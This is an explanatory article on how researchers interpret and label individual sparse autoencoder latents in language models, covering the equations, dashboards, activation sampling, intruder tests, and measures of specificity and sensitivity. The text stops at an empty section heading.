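# How researchers work out what a single sparse autoencoder latent represents

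## What is a dictionary latent, and what does a label claim about it?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. That activity consists of long lists of numbers, and the SAE rewrites each list as a sum of a few parts, called latents, that a person might be able to describe. The method is a form of dictionary learning, in which the full set of latents is the dictionary, so some writers call them dictionary latents. Many papers call them features. The latents have no names after training, so an interpreter studies how a latent behaves and gives it a short description, called a label, such as "Arabic script" or "errors in code".

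SAEs became a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour, largely through two reports from Anthropic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a tiny one-layer model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

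### Tokens, activations and neurons

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or sometimes fragments of a single character, and predicts the next token. It does this through a series of layers, and at each layer it has a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the main activation vector, the residual stream, as a running total. It starts by representing only the token itself. Each layer then adds the outputs of its attention heads, which bring in information from other positions in the text, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at one position. Halfway through the model, the vector at the word "bank" can therefore carry traces of earlier words about rivers or money, but a person cannot see them just by looking at the numbers.

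Inside the MLP, each number in the list is the activation of one neuron. A neuron that took high values only on colour words, for example, would be easy to describe, but many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues found one in their small model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A researcher who knew only that this neuron was active could infer little about the model's input.

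The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which supposes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors, and that this direction may run across many neurons. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. A network could therefore represent far more concepts than it has neurons. The drawback is interference, in which activity along one direction registers faintly along its neighbours. Interference stays low as long as few concepts are present at once. Languages usually meet this condition, since a passage in Korean seldom also contains Arabic. Consistent with this, the neuron whose activity best matched an Arabic-script latent in Bricken and colleagues' model responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

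A neuron can be polysemantic without any superposition, as the same report shows with a small calculation. Suppose that four situations, A to D, are equally common, that each calls for a different next token, and that the network has a single on-off neuron. If the neuron responds only to A, the network predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron responds to both A and B, and so is polysemantic, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7.

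Researchers now disagree about how much superposition there is in the neurons of current models. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the best-known early cases were misreadings, and estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one modern open model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks there is superposition in the residual stream, where it is needed more, but none in the MLP neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If that is right, most of the original motivation for SAEs still holds for the residual stream, where Templeton and colleagues trained theirs and where single coordinates are not especially meaningful.

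### The equations

Write x for an activation vector. The SAE has a bias vector b, which is roughly a typical activation, and for each latent an encoder vector e, a decoder vector d and a bias number c. In the form that Bricken and colleagues use, the activation f of one latent is

f = ReLU( e · (x − b) + c )

The dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The SAE then rebuilds the vector from all m latents:

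reconstruction = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Training adjusts all these numbers to make two things small together: the squared distance between x and its reconstruction, and a penalty on the total size of the activations. Because of the penalty, most latents sit at exactly zero on any given token. In Templeton and colleagues' SAEs, fewer than 300 were active on an average token, out of millions. (Their encoder omits the subtraction of b, and other designs replace ReLU with a different cut-off, but the reading of a latent stays the same.)

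A toy sparse autoencoder has two latents, P and Q, and works on vectors of length three. Let b = (0.5, 0.2, 1.0). Latent P has encoder (1, −0.75, 0), decoder (1, 0, 0) and bias −0.2. On one token, the model's activation vector is x = (3.1, 1.0, 1.3).

1. Subtract b from x, which gives (2.6, 0.8, 0.3).
2. Take the dot product with P's encoder: 2.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.75) + 0.3 × 0 = 2.0.
3. Add the bias: 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8.
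4. Apply ReLU. The number is positive, so P's activation is 1.8.

P therefore contributes 1.8 × (1, 0, 0) to the reconstruction. Latent Q has encoder (0, 1.25, 0), decoder (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the same bias. By the same steps, its activation is 0.8 and it contributes (0.48, 0.64, 0). Adding both contributions to b gives (2.78, 0.84, 1.0), which is close to x but not equal to it. The negative biases slightly reduced each activation, and neither decoder has a component along the third coordinate, so the reconstruction misses the extra 0.3 there.

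### Why the encoder and decoder differ

The encoder vector determines which activation vectors switch the latent on. The decoder vector is what the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is on. Some early SAEs used the same vector for both.

In the toy case, P's and Q's decoders overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.6 (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles). On a second token, only Q's concept is present, so x − b is twice Q's decoder, or (1.2, 1.6, 0). P's encoder gives 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, and the bias lowers the sum to −0.2, so P correctly stays at zero. If P's encoder were the same as its decoder, the sum would be 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0, and P would be active on text unrelated to its concept. The −0.75 in P's encoder prevents this by canceling Q's contribution. A network with more directions than dimensions cannot keep them all at right angles, so such corrections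 are useful throughout the dictionary.

Neel Nanda drew the same distinction, between a "detection" and a "representation" direction, in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023). He trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on a one-layer model and found a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between each latent's encoder and its decoder. The median excludes more than half of the latents, which were almost never active and which he could not interpret.

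The similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors varies a good deal from one SAE to another. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) measured it on two public collections. For SAEs on Google's Gemma-2-9B, the average cosine similarity was about 0.8, falling to about 0.55 in the early layers. For SAEs on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, it was well below the Gemma values at every depth. An interpreter can therefore treat the two vectors as near-copies on some SAEs without much harm, but doing so on others would be a serious mistake. Texts that activate a latent are evidence about its encoder and at best indirect evidence about its decoder.

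### What a label claims

Someone who labels a latent "Arabic script" usually means more than that its top examples were in Arabic. Bricken and colleagues spelled out what they wanted to establish for each latent they studied, and the relevant claims are these:

- **Specificity.** When the latent is active, the concept is usually present. Statisticians call this precision.
- **Sensitivity.** When the concept is present, the latent is usually active. Statisticians call this recall.
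- **Effect.** When the latent is active, it changes what the model does downstream in a way that fits the label.

A label can be right about when a latent is active but wrong about how much the latent covers or what it does, as an invented example shows. An interpreter opens the latent's dashboard, a page that collects its statistics and activating texts, finds the names of rivers in all of the strongest examples, and labels it "river names". In a sample of a million tokens, the latent is active on 200 (an activation density of 0.02%), and 190 of those belong to river names, so specificity is 95%. But the sample contains 1,900 tokens from river names, and the latent missed 1,710 of them, so sensitivity is only 10%. Nearly all of the 190 come from reports of floods, which the interpreter could also have noticed in the top examples. The latent's logit weights, which measure the decoder's direct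 effect on each vocabulary token, are high for "levee", "overflowed" and "sandbags" but not for the names of rivers. "Rivers, in flood reports; predicts flood vocabulary" would be a clumsier label but a much more accurate one.

This mismatch also occurs in neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that pushes the output towards the token "John" in two unrelated settings: text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and text about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. The neuron looks incoherent when judged by its inputs, but its effect on the output is easy to state.

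Researchers do not test the three claims equally often. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues tried to show specificity and effect, but reported that they had trouble measuring sensitivity rigorously. One difficulty is collecting text about a concept without bias. Another is that a latent may represent something narrower than its examples reveal, as the flood latent does, and will then look unreliable on text chosen to fit the label. Effects can also be hard to see in the model's output. Liu and Deng found latents whose main measurable influence is on which positions the next layer's attention heads attend to, rather than on any particular set of output tokens.

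Besides reading the texts that activate a latent, researchers can intervene on it. Because a latent's contribution is f × d, they can subtract it from the activation vector, which sets the latent to zero, or replace f with a large number, and then let the rest of the model run. When Bricken and colleagues set their Arabic-script latent to zero, the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse. When Templeton and colleagues fixed a Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Fixing a code-error latent at a high value on a correct program led the model to predict an error message. These experiments give causal evidence of a latent's effects, which activating texts cannot. They don't show which inputs activate the latent because, as Liu and Deng point out, setting a latent to zero removes what it writes without testing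 what it detects. Setting a latent to ten times its highest observed value may also show what its direction can do more than what it normally does.

### Latents as approximations

An SAE learns to reconstruct activation vectors using only a few active latents at a time. The training objective doesn't require these latents to match the units, if any, that the model computes with. *Beyond a Bag of Features (2026)* therefore uses "feature" for a concept the model operates on and "latent" for a learned direction that may encode one.

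A latent need not be an elementary piece, and which pieces appear depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*) trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of a first and found that latents from a large SAE often split into combinations of latents from a smaller one. The dictionaries are also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted latents may be non-causal or illusory.

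Bricken and colleagues found two pieces of evidence against this, though they were agnostic about whether models are in some basic sense composed of such parts. First, they trained a second model from a different random starting point, trained an SAE on it, and found an Arabic-script latent there too, whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the original's. Shared training text could explain some of that agreement. The second piece of evidence is harder to explain away. The Arabic-script latent had a sensible effect on the model's outputs, even though the SAE never had access to those outputs during training.

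A label can still be meaningful even if the model has no unit of its own that corresponds to the latent. A latent's activation is a fixed calculation on the model's activation vector, so researchers can measure whether it is high on Arabic text and how much Arabic text it misses. These measurements of specificity and sensitivity describe a detector attached to the model, and researchers must also test the label's claim about effect to show that the model uses what the latent detects.

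## What do the texts that activate a latent show?

Researchers usually begin with a latent's dashboard. The public website Neuronpedia hosts dashboards for the latents of many openly released SAEs, and researchers can generate similar pages for a private SAE with the open-source library SAE-Vis. Layouts differ, but most dashboards contain the same few items.

### A dashboard, item by item

Latent 57333 belongs to an SAE for layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models. Its page labels it "arabic script and symbols". A small language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, wrote that label, so it is only a first guess. The label is less likely to bias an interpreter who reads the texts first.

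The texts are short excerpts, with colour marking how strongly the latent was active on each token, because a latent has a separate activation at every position. A dashboard from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the activations as numbers, such as 0.49 on "this", 0.57 on "in" and 1.09 on "mind" for one latent. A list that ranks excerpts by their highest activation would rank this one by its value on "mind", although the latent was already active two tokens earlier.

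The activation histogram shows how often each non-zero value occurs. It typically has a tall pile of small values on the left and a long, thin tail on the right. The activation density, shown near the histogram, is the fraction of tokens on which the latent is active. Another Arabic latent on Neuronpedia has a density of 0.007%, or about one token in 14,000. The same page lists the latent's highest and lowest logit weights, which describe its effect on the output.

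The examples available for a latent depend on the text sample, whose description is easy to overlook. For the Gemma latent, Neuronpedia used 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each, or about 122 million tokens, from two collections of conversations with chatbots. For a latent in a Llama 3.1 8B SAE with the label "various forms of the Arabic script", it used 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens, or about 3 million tokens, from SlimPajama, a general collection of web pages, books and code. A latent with a density of 0.007% would be active on roughly 8,500 tokens of the first sample and 220 of the second. A latent active on one token in a million would give about 120 examples in the first and three in the second, and three are too few to support a label.

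The kind of text sampled also matters. If people seldom discuss a latent's concept with chatbots, the chat sample may contain no good examples of it. The dashboard will still show the texts that activated the latent most strongly, even though they are poor examples of the concept.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

Suppose a neuron's activations reach about 10 on Korean text and about 6 on academic citations, and citations account for nine in ten of its activations. A list of the twenty texts that activate it most strongly will contain only Korean. Bricken and colleagues recognized this weakness in their own earlier work, which had concentrated on top examples. Many neurons seem to have one meaning at their highest activations but have several at lower ones.

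SAE latents usually change less abruptly, but the texts that activate them most strongly can still make them look narrower than they are. Templeton and colleagues studied a Golden Gate Bridge latent whose strongest activations are essentially all on references to the bridge. Its weaker activations include other monuments, similar bridges and nearby tourist attractions. A latent for transit infrastructure is strongly active on trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes, and weakly active on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

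The usual remedy is to read examples from the latent's whole activation range. Bricken and colleagues divided the range between zero and the latent's maximum into 11 even intervals and drew examples from each. A blinded annotator then used a 14-point rubric to score 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The annotator scored each interval against a hypothesis for the whole latent or neuron, so a label that fitted only the strongest activations would score lower on weaker intervals. The hypotheses fitted stronger intervals better. Many latents matched their hypothesis at every level, while others matched it across the top 60% of the range but quickly stopped making sense below that.

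### Even intervals and quantiles

Researchers can also divide the range by rank. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses deciles, ten groups that each contain the same number of activations. The two methods produce very different samples because latents are weakly active far more often than strongly active.

In this invented example, a latent labeled "Arabic script" is active on 1,000 tokens, and its highest activation is 10. Total activation is the number of tokens multiplied by their average activation. The last column assumes that Arabic tokens have the same average activation as the other tokens in their row.

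| Activation | Tokens | Of which Arabic | Average activation | Total activation | Total from Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 800 | 200 | 0.5 | 400 | 100 |
| 2–4 | 140 | 112 | 3 | 420 | 336 |
| 4–6 | 40 | 38 | 5 | 200 | 190 |
| 6–8 | 15 | 15 | 7 | 105 | 105 |
| 8–10 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 45 | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 370 | | 1,170 | 776 |

Sampling up to ten examples from each of the five even intervals would give an interpreter 45 examples, because the top interval has only five. Of these, 35 would have activations above 2. Sampling ten from each decile would give 100 examples, 80 of them below 2, because the bottom eight deciles all lie there. The top decile spans activations from about 3 to 10, and ten examples drawn from it would include, on average, fewer than one above 8.

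Even intervals are therefore better for finding out whether a latent's meaning changes with activation strength, and deciles are better for finding out what a typical activation looks like. However, a single outlier can distort even intervals, because their width depends on the maximum activation. If one token had an activation of 30, each of the five intervals would be 6 wide, and the lowest would contain 980 of the 1,001 tokens.

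### Weighting activations by size

In the table, 66% of the total activation falls on Arabic tokens, although only 37% of the active tokens are Arabic. An interpreter who looked only at the 37% might reject the label. An expected-value plot makes this comparison across the whole range of activations. It is a histogram in which each activation counts in proportion to its size, so a token at 8 counts as much as sixteen tokens at 0.5.

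Bricken and colleagues found that Arabic made up 81% of the tokens that activated their Arabic-script latent. The share rose from 25% where the latent was barely active to 98% where its activation was above 5. Most of the total activation came from Arabic text.

This weighting makes sense if strong activations matter more to the model, and there is a good argument that they do. Doubling a latent's activation doubles its contribution to the reconstruction, and in a one-layer model that contribution affects the output scores almost linearly. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic latent, predictions suffered more where the latent had been more active. They concede that for deeper models the argument depends on conjectures and isn't conclusive. Templeton and colleagues nevertheless take the same view of Claude 3 Sonnet, and are not too concerned about low specificity among very weak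 activations.

The argument concerns single tokens, though, and weak activations are numerous. In the toy table, the lowest activation range supplies about a third of the total activation, while the five strongest tokens supply 4%. Weak activations also matter when someone uses a latent as an alarm and counts every non-zero activation as a hit, because they cause most of the false alarms. In the table, 600 of the 630 non-Arabic tokens have activations below 2.

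### What weak activations might mean

Researchers have several explanations for why weak activations fit labels poorly, and more than one may apply to the same latent.

Some of the apparent errors may come from the test. Bricken and colleagues used an automatic check for Arabic characters, which treated spaces and punctuation as non-Arabic because other scripts use them too, so an activation on a line break within an Arabic passage looked like a mistake. The label may also be slightly wrong in a way that is obvious only at low activations.

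Alternatively, the activation may reflect the model's confidence that a token is Arabic. Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model was weak, and its tokenizer often split Arabic characters into pieces, so the model may often have been uncertain. If so, an activation level at which a quarter of the tokens are Arabic is not an error, just as a 25% forecast of rain is not an error if it rains on a quarter of the days with that forecast.

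Weak activations may also mark related ideas, as they seem to for the Golden Gate Bridge latent. If so, they help an interpreter see how far the concept extends.

Interference from unrelated directions would make a latent activate on text that doesn't fit its label. Suppose such a direction has a strength of 20 in the activation vector and an overlap of 0.05 with the latent's encoder vector. It adds 20 × 0.05 = 1.0 to the encoder's sum, so a latent with a bias of −0.2 would have an activation of 0.8. Small overlaps like this rarely produce large values, so these errors are mostly weak activations.

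Finally, the SAE may have learned the direction badly. A latent at a slight angle to the ideal direction would behave inconsistently at low activations. A dictionary that is too small could have a similar effect, because concepts without their own latent may weakly activate many other latents.

Reading texts from the low activation range helps separate these cases. Borderline inputs suggest uncertainty, recognisable neighbours suggest related concepts, and unrelated text suggests either interference or a badly learned direction, which are hard to tell apart by reading. In a comparison by Bricken and colleagues, the matching Arabic latent from their second model was more specific than the original for activations between 0 and 1, which suggests that training accounts for some of the nonspecific activation. Both the model and the SAE were new, so the comparison doesn't show which was responsible.

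Researchers can also remove weak activations. Templeton and colleagues found that setting activations below a threshold to zero could improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) built such a threshold into the SAE with JumpReLU, a function that sets a latent to zero below a learned threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. An ordinary ReLU can exclude the same false positives only with a lower bias, which also shrinks every correct activation. The histogram for a JumpReLU latent starts at the threshold, so a latent with no messy examples may have a high threshold rather than represent an especially clean concept.

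### The intruder test

People may also see a pattern in the activating texts that they can't put into words. Paulo and Belrose therefore designed a test that doesn't use labels. The participant sees five excerpts of 32 tokens. Four activate the latent, all at strengths from the same randomly chosen decile. The fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. Markers highlight the active tokens in the four genuine examples and a similar number of randomly chosen tokens in the intruder, so that the highlighting alone doesn't reveal the intruder. The participant has to pick the intruder, and random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

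They ran the test on SAEs trained at four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model, and did the human part themselves. They did not know which decile an excerpt came from, and they mixed the latents so that consecutive questions rarely concerned the same latent. Across 56 latents, human accuracy averaged 65% and reached 78% in the highest deciles. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

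Weak activations are harder to interpret than strong ones, but they aren't just noise. Accuracy in the lowest deciles was well above chance, and above 75% for the most interpretable latents. However, these SAEs allow only 32 active latents per token, which removes many weak activations. Accuracy in the lowest deciles might be lower for an ordinary ReLU SAE.

The score for any one latent is rough, because a person saw only 10 to 20 questions about it on average. With ten questions, a latent whose true accuracy is 65% could easily score 50% or 80%. A reader can also spot the intruder without knowing exactly what the common pattern is. The invented flood latent from the previous section would probably pass, since a reader could spot an intruder among reports of flooded rivers whether they had "rivers" or "floods" in mind.

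A latent can score well within each decile even if the deciles differ in meaning. In a second version of the test, all five excerpts activate the latent, but one comes from a different decile. If a latent marked one concept as present or absent, strong and weak examples would look alike and accuracy would be near chance, 20%. If it measured the degree of something, distant deciles would be easier to tell apart than neighbouring ones, and accuracy would not depend on whether the intruder was stronger or weaker than the other four excerpts.

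Paulo and Belrose gave this version to Llama 3.1 70B, a language model. With four excerpts from the top decile and one from the bottom, Llama found the intruder 51% of the time. When most of the excerpts were weak, it essentially never beat chance, and its accuracy fell to about 13% when the intruder was strong. This may be because the strong excerpt is the clearest example of whatever the five have in common, which makes one of the weak ones look like the intruder. The results rule out the idea that most of these latents are simple on-off markers of a single concept, but they aren't clear evidence that the latents measure degree.

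### What density shows

Density can show that a label is too broad. In Bricken and colleagues' training data, 0.13% of tokens were Arabic. If Arabic were equally common in the sample behind the Neuronpedia latent with a density of 0.007%, that latent could be active on at most about 5% of Arabic tokens. "Arabic text" would then be far too broad a label. The automatic label on the page also mentions a focus on place names and identifiers.

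A latent that rarely activates may not be worth interpreting. Of the 4,096 latents in Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary, 168 were dead, meaning they activated on none of 100 million examples, and another 292 activated on fewer than one in a million. In some of their other dictionaries, a log-scale histogram of how often latents activated had two peaks, for example near one token in ten million and one in 100,000. Almost all the latents around the more frequent peak were interpretable and almost none around the rarer one, although they call this evidence anecdotal. They thought the rarer cluster was a by-product of SAE training, and found that longer training removed more of it.

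Neel Nanda's replication suggests a different explanation. In a comment published with the report by Bricken and colleagues, he noted that nearly all the rare latents in his own dictionary had the same encoder vector. On one input, 95% of them were active at once. The same direction appeared with different random seeds, so he suspected it was a real property of the model, but he couldn't work out what it represented.

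His cluster's cut-off of one token in 10,000 would have excluded many of the latents that Bricken and colleagues found interpretable. No single density cut-off separates good latents from bad across SAEs, so an interpreter should compare a latent's density with the distribution in its own SAE.

At the other extreme, dense latents are active on more than 10% of tokens, and their top examples often seem to have nothing in common. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that these latents tended to be less interpretable, but that there were fewer than 80 in a dictionary of about 131,000 (under 0.06%). Researchers had reason to suspect that dense latents were also by-products of training.

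Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents are artifacts of SAE training, using Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They removed the directions of an SAE's dense latents from the model's activation vectors and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. The dense latents therefore reflected signals already in the model's activations.

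Dense latents also tend to come in pairs whose encoder vectors are nearly opposite to each other, as are their decoder vectors. The two latents cover opposite directions along one line, so an interpreter who reads only one of them sees half of the signal. Some pairs track a token's distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. Others help regulate how certain the model's next-token prediction is, and these are hard to interpret from their activating tokens.

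Sun and colleagues cast doubt on the practice of collecting a latent's examples from many documents. They describe a pair of latents that, in one text, seemed to follow facts about casinos and the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two latents seemed to follow healthcare and a press conference. To test this, they pushed the model's activations towards one latent or the other and asked a language model to judge which latent's examples the generated text resembled. For the pairs with the clearest effects, the judge was undecided in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53–80% when they came from other texts. These latents may mark whichever topic is current instead of having a fixed meaning.

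Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents they found, and they suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of rarer signals. A list of top excerpts doesn't help much with a latent that is active on a third of all tokens. Researchers have to follow the latent and its opposite through whole documents and note where activity switches from one to the other.

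## How is a label tested for specificity and sensitivity?

A dashboard shows only text that activated the latent, so it can't show how much text about the same concept didn't activate it. An interpreter has to collect text about the concept some other way and check where the latent is active. Most of the difficulty in testing a label is collecting that text.

### Counting hits and misses

Suppose a sample of 1,000,000 tokens contains 1,000 that belong to a concept, and a latent is active on 1,200 tokens, 900 of which belong to the concept.

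| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent active | 900 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Latent inactive | 100 | 998,700 | 998,800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Specificity is the share of the latent's active tokens that belong to the concept. Sensitivity is the share of the concept's tokens on which the latent is active. If a latent is active on 1,200 tokens, and 900 of them are among the concept's 1,000 tokens, its specificity is 900 / 1,200, or 75%, and its sensitivity is 900 / 1,000, or 90%.

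In statistics and medicine, "specificity" instead means the true negative rate, the share of cases without the condition that test negative. In this example that is 998,700 / 999,000, or 99.97%, but this high rate means very little because the concept is rare. A latent active on 1,200 tokens chosen at random would have a true negative rate of 99.88%, although only about one of those tokens would belong to the concept.

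Some studies report a single number instead, the Pearson correlation between the latent and the concept. If both are simply on or off, the correlation here is

(900 × 998,700 − 300 × 100) / √(1,200 × 1,000 × 999,000 × 998,800) ≈ 0.82

For a rare concept, the correlation is approximately the square root of specificity times sensitivity, here √(0.75 × 0.90). A low correlation therefore doesn't show which of the two is low.

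Specificity also depends on how common the concept is in the sample. Suppose a second sample had only 100 of the concept's tokens per million and the latent made mistakes at the same rates. The latent would be active on 90 of those tokens and about 300 others, so its specificity would fall from 75% to 23%. Two dashboards that use different text samples can therefore report different specificities for the same latent.

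An interpreter can usually raise specificity by ignoring weak activations, but this lowers sensitivity. If a threshold removed 250 of the 300 false positives and 150 of the 900 hits, specificity would rise to 94% and sensitivity would fall to 75%. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests SAEs on artificial activations built from known features, so the right answer is available for every input. In these tests, there was a similar trade-off between SAEs: those with more latents active at once had higher recall and lower precision.

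A simulation in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows why a label needs both tests. It starts with a neuron that matches its label perfectly, then changes the label. When the label covered only half of the inputs that activated the neuron, specificity fell by half but sensitivity stayed perfect. The reverse happened when the label covered twice as many inputs as it should have. (The paper scores how well the label predicts the neuron, rather than how well the neuron detects the concept, so its "precision" corresponds to sensitivity here and its "recall" to specificity.) An interpreter who checks only specificity will miss a label that is too broad, such as "river names" for the flood latent.

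Correlation fell in both cases when calculated on a representative sample. Some earlier studies had saved effort by using a mix of top examples and random text. On that mix, correlation hardly changed when a rare neuron's label was too broad, because random text contains few of the cases the label wrongly includes.

### Proxies for simple concepts

For a few concepts, a short program can decide which tokens belong. Bricken and colleagues wrote such programs, which they called proxies, for Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing binary data as text with an alphabet of 64 characters. Each proxy gives a string s the score

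log( P(s | context) / P(s) )

P(s | context) is the probability of the string s within a context such as a DNA sequence, and P(s) is its probability in the whole dataset. The score is positive if the string is more likely in the context than in the whole dataset. The score uses logarithms because a latent's activation affects the model's output scores roughly linearly, and those output scores behave like log-probabilities. A useful latent should therefore track the log-likelihood of its context.

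They estimated P(s) by multiplying together the overall frequencies of the tokens in the string, ignoring their order. They estimated P(s | context) differently for each concept. For base64, they assumed a random string in which each of the 64 characters has a probability of 1/64 and any other character has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. For DNA, they gave A, T, C and G a probability of 1/4 each.

Languages are not random strings of characters, so the proxies for scripts use Bayes' rule to turn the ratio into P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic). The numerator is 1 if every character in the string belongs to the Arabic blocks of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, and 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. Arabic makes up 0.13% of tokens, so the natural log of the ratio would be about 6.6 for a purely Arabic string and about −16 for a string with one non-Arabic character. For tokens that are only a fragment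 of a character, the researchers sampled occurrences of the token and used the fraction that came from the script.

The score also depends on where the string starts. A latent's activation at one token can depend on the tokens before it, so scoring each token alone would be too crude. Scoring the whole text up to that point would be worse, because a single ordinary word before a DNA sequence would make the score far too low. The researchers therefore scored strings with different starting points, all ending at the current token, and kept the highest score.

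In an invented example, a text contains the tokens "(", "CAT" and "GG", whose overall frequencies are 0.5%, 0.001% and 0.002%. Assume that the DNA proxy gives characters outside its alphabet the same 10⁻¹⁰ as the base64 proxy does. At the token "GG", the possible scores, using natural logarithms, are:

- "GG" alone: ln( (1/4)² / 0.00002 ) ≈ 8.0
- "CATGG": ln( (1/4)⁵ / (0.00001 × 0.00002) ) ≈ 15.4
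- "(CATGG": 15.4 + ln( 10⁻¹⁰ / 0.005 ) ≈ −2.3

The highest score is 15.4, so the proxy classifies this position as DNA. However, "CAT" alone would score 7.4, even in a sentence about a CAT scan. Bricken and colleagues avoided that mistake by requiring strings of at least two tokens for the DNA proxy. In "(CAT scan)", the shortest allowed string ending at "CAT" is "(CAT", which scores about −10.

### When the proxy is wrong

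For the DNA latent, any positive score counted as DNA and any negative score as not DNA. This yes-or-no answer had a correlation of 0.8 with the latent's activations. At face value, that suggests the latent tracks DNA well but makes a noticeable number of mistakes.

They then read random examples of agreement and disagreement at several activation levels. In all but two of the disagreements, the latent was responding to a real DNA sequence that the proxy's strict alphabet excluded. For example, the proxy failed when a space separated two triplets, as in "TGG AGT". The latent was also active on the punctuation in "5'-TCT". That prefix isn't DNA, but DNA should follow it, and turning the latent off made the model's predictions of the following text worse. In the one kind of case where the proxy was right and the latent was inactive, the latent became active on the next token.

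The base64 latent had a correlation of only 0.38 with its proxy, although its activating texts were quite specific to base64. The proxy was probably too broad. Hexadecimal strings pass it easily because they are unlike ordinary text and use only digits and the letters A to F, which are all base64 characters. But the SAE has a different latent for them. The base64 latent also misses single digits within base64 strings, which another latent covers. A proxy that is too broad could lower the score this far by itself. If a latent were either on or off, and were active only on strings that passed the proxy, a correlation of 0.38 would mean that it was active on about 14% of them (0.38² ≈ 0.14). The other 86% could all be text that doesn't belong to the concept.

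The Hebrew latent's correlation was 0.55, and some of the shortfall seems to come from the latent itself. Hebrew characters often split into two tokens, and another latent is active on the first token and predicts the second token. The Arabic script latent's correlation was 0.74, and other latents also respond to Arabic script.

These results suggest using the correlation to find cases where the latent and the proxy disagree, which someone then has to read. Otherwise an interpreter could reject a good latent because the proxy is poor. But a reader who already believes the label may be too quick to explain away the latent's errors. Bricken and colleagues partly guarded against this by checking the latent's effect on predictions, as with the "5'-" prefix.

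They chose these latents partly because these were easy to test. They had no simple proxy for most other latents, such as one for text about fantasy games. They put more effort into specificity than sensitivity because their main concern was polysemanticity, and a latent that is active only in one rare context can't be responding to several unrelated things.

### A rubric for abstract concepts

Most latents of interest in a large model represent concepts that no character-counting program can recognise. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues replaced the proxy with a language model. They gave Claude 3 Opus a proposed label and a text with the activating part highlighted, and asked for a score from 0 to 3:

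- 0: the label has nothing to do with the text.
- 1: the label fits something in the text, but not near the highlighted part, or it fits only vaguely.
- 2: the label fits the highlighted part loosely, or fits the text close to it.
- 3: the label cleanly identifies the highlighted part.

Templeton and colleagues had a model score about 1,000 activations for each of four latents, labeled as the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure, and monuments and tourist attractions. For all four, the model rated the strongest activations as highly consistent with the label, and scores fell as activations weakened. The researchers checked a number of the ratings by hand. They had picked these latents for their simple interpretations, so the scores aren't typical of the whole dictionary.

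The blog post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that, on the same ratings, the median text on which the Golden Gate Bridge latent is active scores as irrelevant to the bridge. It compares naming the latent after its strongest examples to naming water "the drowning liquid". One reply agrees that labels shouldn't rest on maximum activations but argues that activations should be weighted by their size, as in an expected-value plot. The disagreement is about which activations the label is meant to cover. "Golden Gate Bridge" describes the latent's strong activations fairly well but its typical activation poorly, so a specificity figure needs to come with the threshold above which it holds.

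This kind of rubric is also limited because the rater sees only texts that activated the latent. The scores therefore contain no information about texts that fit the label but did not activate it.

### Looking for the missed texts

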